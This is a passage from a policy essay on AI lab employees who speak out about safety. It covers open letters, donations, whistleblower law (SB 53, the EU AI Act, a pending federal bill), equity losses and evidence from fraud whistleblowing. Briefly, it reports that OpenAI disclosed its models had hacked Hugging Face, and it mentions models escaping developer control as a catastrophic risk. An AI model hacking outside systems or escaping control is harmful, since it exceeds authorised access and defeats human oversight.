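Foreign citizens working in the United States face an additional risk, which the sum in the first section leaves out. Someone on an H-1B visa, a common permit for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Christian Ryan of Anthropic identified himself as a foreign national in his comment on the letter, but he was supporting a request that his employer had endorsed. Foreign citizens without permanent residence could not have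 donated to the campaign against Leading the Future, because US law bars them from donating in elections.

### Lower cost, greater alarm or safety in company

In June 2024 one current lab employee signed an open letter by name, and two years later well over a thousand people signed another. Speaking out may have become less risky in that time. Employees may also be more frightened of what they are building, or more willing to speak when many others do.

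Some people took part in more than one of these acts, so counting the acts overstates the number of people involved. Jain spoke publicly about Leading the Future and signed the July letter, while Wolfe criticised the group and gave money to its opponent. Leike and Ziegler had each taken a public stand in 2024. A fairly small circle of safety researchers accounts for much of the riskier activity, although the July letter drew signatures from far beyond it.

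If dissent had become less risky in general, more employees would also be speaking alone and about specific failures. Some did speak alone in 2026, including Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Wang at OpenAI and Evan Hubinger at Anthropic. Sneha Revanur, the president of Encode, told Fearn that the donations suggested OpenAI staff felt able to "criticize and even flatly oppose the actions of their leaders." Her group helped to organise the July letter, so she is not a neutral observer, but OpenAI staff did openly criticise a cause their company's president supported. None of these public statements exposed a particular safety failure, so they show little about what employees risk by doing that.

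Alarm also grew. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Matthew Rahtz of Google commented that even after three years of testing what AI can do, the recent pace had been "a shock". Mowshowitz went too far in taking the number of signatures as proof that many lab employees were "terrified", since only 76 of the first 1,171 signatories added a comment and some of those comments were lukewarm. Still, greater alarm can lead people to speak even if the cost of dissent hasn't changed.

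OpenAI staff did not speak publicly about the October dismissals, and their level of alarm alone does not explain why. The danger had not lessened since July, when they had a letter to sign that already carried an executive's name, but nobody prepared such a letter in October.

The 2024 letter would test these explanations better because its four requests were aimed at the labs themselves. An organiser could privately ask the 1,386 people who signed in July whether they would sign those requests by name if their bosses did not, and count how many say yes.

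## Company policy, law and equity prices as other explanations

Far more lab employees took a public stand in 2026 than in 2024. Between those years, some dissenters received press honours and donor money, but OpenAI also withdrew the exit terms that had threatened vested equity, California passed a law for staff who work on AI safety, and OpenAI's valuation rose more than tenfold. These last three changes affected even employees unknown to journalists and donors, although the rise in share prices may have made dissent harder for some of them.

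### Press pressure on a company

OpenAI's promise in May 2024 removed the largest known financial threat to any dissenter, for nearly every former employee at once and at no cost to donors. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) attributes the retreat to media coverage and says the law had offered Kokotajlo "scant protection". Koch runs AIWI, which campaigns for stronger laws, so he has a reason to stress how weak the existing ones were. But the dates support the paper's account, since OpenAI gave way six days after Piper's article and California's law for AI safety staff took effect only in January 2026.

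The press therefore did lower the cost of dissent, but by embarrassing OpenAI rather than by honouring dissenters. TIME's profile of Kokotajlo came out more than three months after the company had changed its terms. Embarrassment also works only on terms that look bad once people read them, such as the clawback of vested equity. Cancelling unvested shares when somebody resigns is ordinary practice, and no lab is known to have given it up under press criticism.

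### California's two statutes

California's general whistleblower statute protects employees of any company who report suspected breaches of the law to the government or to a superior. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) added protection for some AI staff who report dangers that don't involve a breach of the law. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

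SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public that results from a catastrophic risk, and the developer may not enforce a contract that stops them. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

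These employees can also report a breach of SB 53 itself, which may prove the more useful protection. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The engineer whose lab cut a round of testing from two months to one week could report a violation if the lab's published framework promised two months, without having to prove that a catastrophe was likely. If the framework promised only "appropriate testing", the engineer would still have to argue that the cut was dangerous.

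Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), they must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to officers and directors. OpenAI already had a hotline in 2024, but the law adds a duty to reply, which gives an employee a dated record to show a court if the company later dismisses them.

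SB 53 does not protect most of a lab's workforce. It probably did not cover Coxon, because he worked on pre-training, and it does not cover contractors who rate a model's answers. It also does not protect anyone who goes to a newspaper, a non-profit or the public.

### Europe and the bill in Congress

Article 87 of the EU AI Act, which took effect in August 2026, applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive covers employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants and colleagues who help them. If a company punishes someone after a report, the company has to prove that it had another reason. The directive also protects disclosure to the public when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

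But a whistleblower's report must concern a breach of EU law. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so careless testing may well count as a breach, but a general fear about superintelligence does not. A researcher dismissed in San Francisco would also find it hard to enforce European rights against an American employer.

Many Google DeepMind staff work in London, where British employment law has long protected workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger is legal. But it rarely protects those who go straight to the press.

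The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would go further than California's law. Any current or former employee or contractor could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced model, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger". They could tell a regulator, any member of Congress or a superior with power to act. Those who won a retaliation case would get their jobs back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and their legal costs. No contract could waive these rights.

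The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has not become law. Sen. Chuck Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It has wide support, and *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, lists 22 groups behind a letter to the chairman of the committee responsible. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), but this need not hurt the bill, since three of its six original Senate sponsors are Democrats.

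| Law | Position in December 2026 | Who may rely on it | What they may report | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general statute | In force | Employees of any company in the state | A suspected breach of law | Dangers that break no law |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers' employees who manage serious safety risks | A danger of catastrophe, or a breach of SB 53 | Most engineers and all contractors |
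| Article 87 of the EU AI Act | In force since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, applicants and their helpers | A breach of the AI Act | Dangers that breach no EU rule |
| British employment law | In force | Employees and other workers | A breach of law, or a danger to health or safety | Most disclosures straight to the press |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not passed | Employees and contractors, current and former | A breach of federal law, a security lapse, or a neglected danger | The press, non-profits and outside evaluators |

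Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could alter California's protections. As introduced by two House members in July 2026, it would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Its Democratic author has since been rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Congress has not settled the wording, so it is unclear whether SB 53's employment rules would survive.

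### How far the law reached the known cases

Hardly any of the public acts of dissent since 2024 had statutory protection. Kokotajlo, Leike and the thirteen signatories spoke before SB 53 existed. Coxon spoke to the public. Korbak and Balesni talked to outside safety groups, which even the federal bill leaves out. Bullock and Arnold point out that it would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdogs. So the new statutes can't explain why more people spoke in 2026, although they may have encouraged internal reports that the public doesn't see.

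The OpenAI employees who gave money to political opponents of the company's president probably had the strongest legal protection of all the dissenters. Two old sections of California's Labor Code forbid employers from controlling employees' political activity. A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous is therefore safer donating to a candidate who agrees than telling a reporter.

Even an employee whom the law covers has to show a link between the report and the punishment. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues,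 2026), an analysis of the federal bill, recommends that Congress create a presumption of retaliation when the punishment comes within 90 days of a protected report. California already has such a presumption for some employment claims. Employers could rebut the proposed federal presumption with evidence, so a lab could still dismiss someone who really had harassed a colleague.

Experience with older laws suggests caution. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under the act, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary, according to Gitau and colleagues. Congress later extended the protection to such subsidiaries. Anthropic became a publicly traded company in November 2026, so its staff now have this protection, while OpenAI's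 do not. An Anthropic employee who thought the company had misled investors about a failed safety test could now have a federal claim without any AI-specific law.

### What a court would pay for lost shares

The federal bill provides for double back pay but does not mention equity. Gitau and colleagues think it probably lets employees recover vested shares, and perhaps unvested ones. But courts have often treated the value of such shares as speculative, and one recently held that stock options are not wages. Using self-reported data, Gitau and colleagues estimate that the median pay of Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity, so an award that excluded shares would leave out about half of an engineer's income.

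Suppose the invented engineer from the first section, whose cost of dissent was $1.75 million, wins in court and the court counts only the pay lost between jobs. Doubling that $150,000 gives $300,000, and the lab also pays the $100,000 legal bill, so the engineer gets back $400,000, or 23% of the loss. If the court also counted and doubled the $1 million in unvested shares, the award would be $2.4 million, more than the whole loss. The word missing from the bill is therefore worth $2 million to this engineer, far more than any support that donors have offered to people without a reputation.

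The engineer would still have to win, so at even odds the smaller award has an expected value of $200,000 when they decide to speak, twice the value of a fund certain to pay their lawyer. They would also have to pay the lawyer for perhaps two years before receiving any of the award, so a legal right is worth more to someone who also has a defence fund.

### What a fixed stake is worth

When Kokotajlo left in 2024, investors valued OpenAI at about $80 billion. National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026) gives $500 billion for October 2025 and $852 billion for 31 March 2026. TIME estimated that Kokotajlo's stake was worth $2 million in 2024, which was 0.0025% of the company. The same percentage was worth $21.3 million at the March 2026 valuation.

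| Date | OpenAI's valuation | Value of a 0.0025% stake | Part of it that $4.49 million would replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | $80 billion | $2.0 million | All of it, more than twice over |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $12.5 million | 36% |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | $21.3 million | 21% |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $31.3 million | 14% |

The last column uses the amount that donors gave Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project in 2025. By late 2026, that amount would have covered only about a seventh of the value of an equity stake like his.

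The stake figures leave out dilution, the shrinking of each holder's percentage when a company issues new shares. OpenAI raised $122 billion in the round that closed in March 2026, which gave the new investors about 14% of the company and reduced an old stake of $21.3 million to $18.3 million. Earlier rounds and new grants to staff reduced it further. If dilution took 30% in all, the stake would still have been worth $14.9 million, more than seven times its 2024 value. OpenAI also capped profits on its old units until it restructured in October 2025, so some holders may have gained less before then and more afterward.

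The growth matters most for people who have held their shares longest. A lab usually sets a new employee's grant in dollars, so an engineer who joined in March 2026 with $2 million of stock risked losing $2 million. A colleague who received the same dollar amount in 2024 had perhaps $15 million at stake by then. Long-serving staff tend to know more about how a lab has handled risks, and they have become the most expensive for a donor to compensate.

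Donors cannot keep up with the rise in equity prices. The October 2025 restructuring left current and former employees with about 26% of OpenAI. At a $500 billion valuation, that stake was worth $130 billion, and replacing 1% of it would have taken $1.3 billion. Anthropic's valuation rose even faster, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to at least $850 billion in reported offers thirteen months later. Some potential donors hold the same shares and can now give more, but no fund has yet offered to cover anyone's equity.

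A rising share price also makes it harder to settle afterwards how much an employee lost. Unvested OpenAI stock worth $1 million when an employee was dismissed in October 2025 would have been worth $1.7 million by March 2026, before dilution. National Law Review notes that the choice of valuation date can therefore matter enormously in court. A donor who promised to cover an employee's full loss would also have to choose a date, and might owe far more by the time the money was due.

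### Staff who can afford to leave

Rising share prices have also made some employees rich enough not to need help. A researcher with $4 million in unvested shares and $300,000 in savings would lose 93% of their wealth by resigning, an even larger proportion than Kokotajlo expected to lose. If the same researcher had first sold $10 million of vested shares, losing the $4 million would reduce their wealth by 28%. At a 4% return, the $10 million would yield $400,000 a year before tax, twice the starting salary for many OpenAI jobs.

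OpenAI's October 2025 tender offer gave many people a financial cushion. Sellers received almost $11 million each on average, though the typical seller probably got less and newer employees could not take part. Private markets have also grown. According to National Law Review, AI companies' share of trading volume on Forge Global, a marketplace for private shares, rose from about 2% in 2022 to 44% in 2025, but these markets are still thin compared with the amount of stock outstanding.

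Public dissent rose along with OpenAI's valuation, whereas it should have fallen if high share prices mainly frightened people into silence. Wealth may have freed people to speak, but growing alarm about the technology could also explain the increase, and most of the 2026 signatories took little risk anyway. Coxon's case does not settle the question, because he apparently still held his OpenAI shares.

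Anthropic's listing should provide better evidence. If money keeps staff from leaving, resignations should increase once they can sell most of their stock in spring 2027, and some of those leaving may criticise the company. Still, wealthy employees may stay because they like the work or because their remaining shares are still vesting.

### Who hires a critic

Recognition probably did little to help the three critics of OpenAI who later joined Anthropic. Leike got his job there before any magazine had honoured a dissenter and before donors had paid for anything. Saunders and Ziegler are not known to have received any public honour.

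Demand for their skills is a better explanation. National Law Review reports that senior AI leaders at growing companies routinely receive equity packages of $4 million to $15 million, and labs that pay that much have reason to overlook a critical post on X. Nobody has compared the offers the three received with those of equally skilled colleagues who left quietly in any published work, so it is unknown whether criticism helped or hurt them.

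Non-profits cannot hire many people. The AI Futures Project has seven staff and the Alignment Research Center lists five full-time researchers. If the labs employ 14,000 to 17,000 people and 1% resigned in protest, 140 to 170 people would be looking for work. Most would have to apply to another lab or leave the field. A rival lab might welcome two or three famous critics of its competitor but be much less willing to hire a hundred people who had just resigned in protest.

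A researcher who moves to a non-profit also loses access to computing power, which the sum in the first section omits. Labs increasingly treat access to chips as part of an employee's pay, and renting one of Nvidia's H100 chips costs between $1.38 and $11.01 an hour, according to National Law Review. A project that kept 100 of them busy for a year would cost between $1.2 million and $9.6 million. Unlike a forecaster such as Kokotajlo, a researcher who trains models to study their failures needs that computing power, and a rival lab may be the only employer able to supply it.

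### Evidence from other industries

Research on corporate fraud gives a clearer test of whether money or recognition makes employees speak. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and traced who first exposed each one. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did.

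"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" compares health care with other industries. The government pays for much of American health care, so an employee who exposes fraud there can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Employees revealed 41% of the health-care frauds and 14% of the others. The paper found little evidence that the prospect of a better reputation motivated people to expose fraud, except for journalists on big stories. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure or saw their duties change significantly.

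The comparison isn't an experiment. Employees may recognise false bills more easily than other frauds, and the sample contains only detected frauds. But a threefold difference is large, and suggests that a reward an employee can expect beforehand has more effect than honours that might follow.

The Securities and Exchange Commission now pays such rewards on a larger scale, with more than $2.2 billion going to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold. The average award, about $5 million, would cover even the well-known researcher's $4 million in unvested shares. But the commission receives thousands of tips a year and rewards very few of them, usually after a long wait.

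AI staff would seldom qualify for such rewards, and the federal AI bill offers none. Legal 500 suggests that an employee could use the False Claims Act if a company cheated the government, for example by overstating what its AI does. The act might cover a report that a lab used invented safety results to sell a model to a federal agency, but it would not cover Coxon's warning that the industry is gambling with human lives.

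Money does not seem to make up for everything whistleblowers lose. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 people who had helped the government win cases against drug makers. Their net awards ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million. Most thought their award was small compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers. All said the reward had not motivated them, though people who have received millions may be reluctant to say otherwise.

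Older survey evidence is bleaker. Rothschild and Miethe (1999), in *Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation*, found that about two thirds of the whistleblowers they studied had lost their jobs or retired under pressure, and that a similar share believed employers in their field had blacklisted them. People who had a bad experience may be more willing to answer such a survey. Neither study followed people's incomes through tax or payroll records, so both are better evidence of careers ending than of earnings ten years later.

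AI researchers have done better than that so far. Their skills are scarcer than a hospital accountant's, a rival lab may share their opinion of their former employer, and most of them criticised policy rather than exposing a crime. The older findings probably fit a lab's recruiters, office managers and support staff more closely, since they compete in the ordinary job market.

### Whether payment weakens a warning

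Some people would object to donors covering the whole cost of dissent, even if they could. Listeners believed Kokotajlo partly because he seemed to have given up most of his wealth, while Coxon lost some credibility by keeping his OpenAI shares. Goertzel used a small scholarship to cast doubt on Coxon's motives, and critics could do this much more easily to a dissenter who had been fully compensated.

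The objection is logical, because people will rarely give up a million dollars to deliver a warning they don't believe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 lab employees have a sound concern and 50 have an exaggerated one. Without support, 10 of the first group and 1 of the second speak out, so 91% of the warnings the public hears are sound. If donors cover every loss, 30 of the first group and 15 of the second speak out, and the figure falls to 67%.

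On the same numbers, though, the public never hears from 40 of the 50 people with a sound concern when there is no support, and misses only 20 when there is. Those it misses are disproportionately people with mortgages, visas, children or small savings. If people are believed only when they sacrifice something, mostly the rich will be able to warn anyone. That rule also misleads listeners, because giving up $1 million is much stronger evidence of sincerity from someone with $1.2 million than from someone with $50 million.

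A speaker's credibility matters less when someone can check the warning. Suppose an outside evaluator with access to the lab could examine each claim and judge it correctly nine times in ten. Of the 45 people who spoke with support, 27 with sound concerns would pass, along with one or two of the others. About 95% of the warnings that passed would then be sound, a higher share than when speaking out required sacrifice. An engineer who reports a shortened test can point to a date and a log, but nobody can check a forecast that AI will escape human control by 2027 until that year, so its audience must rely mostly on the speaker's record and motives.

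How much suspicion a dissenter faces also depends on the kind of payment. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays only after a tip has led to a penalty, so the government has already tested the claim. A legal defence fund pays a lawyer and doesn't enrich the dissenter. A job at a rival lab invites more suspicion, because the new employer profits when the old one looks reckless. A large gift to a dissenter whose claims nobody can check would invite the most, and no donor is known to have made one.
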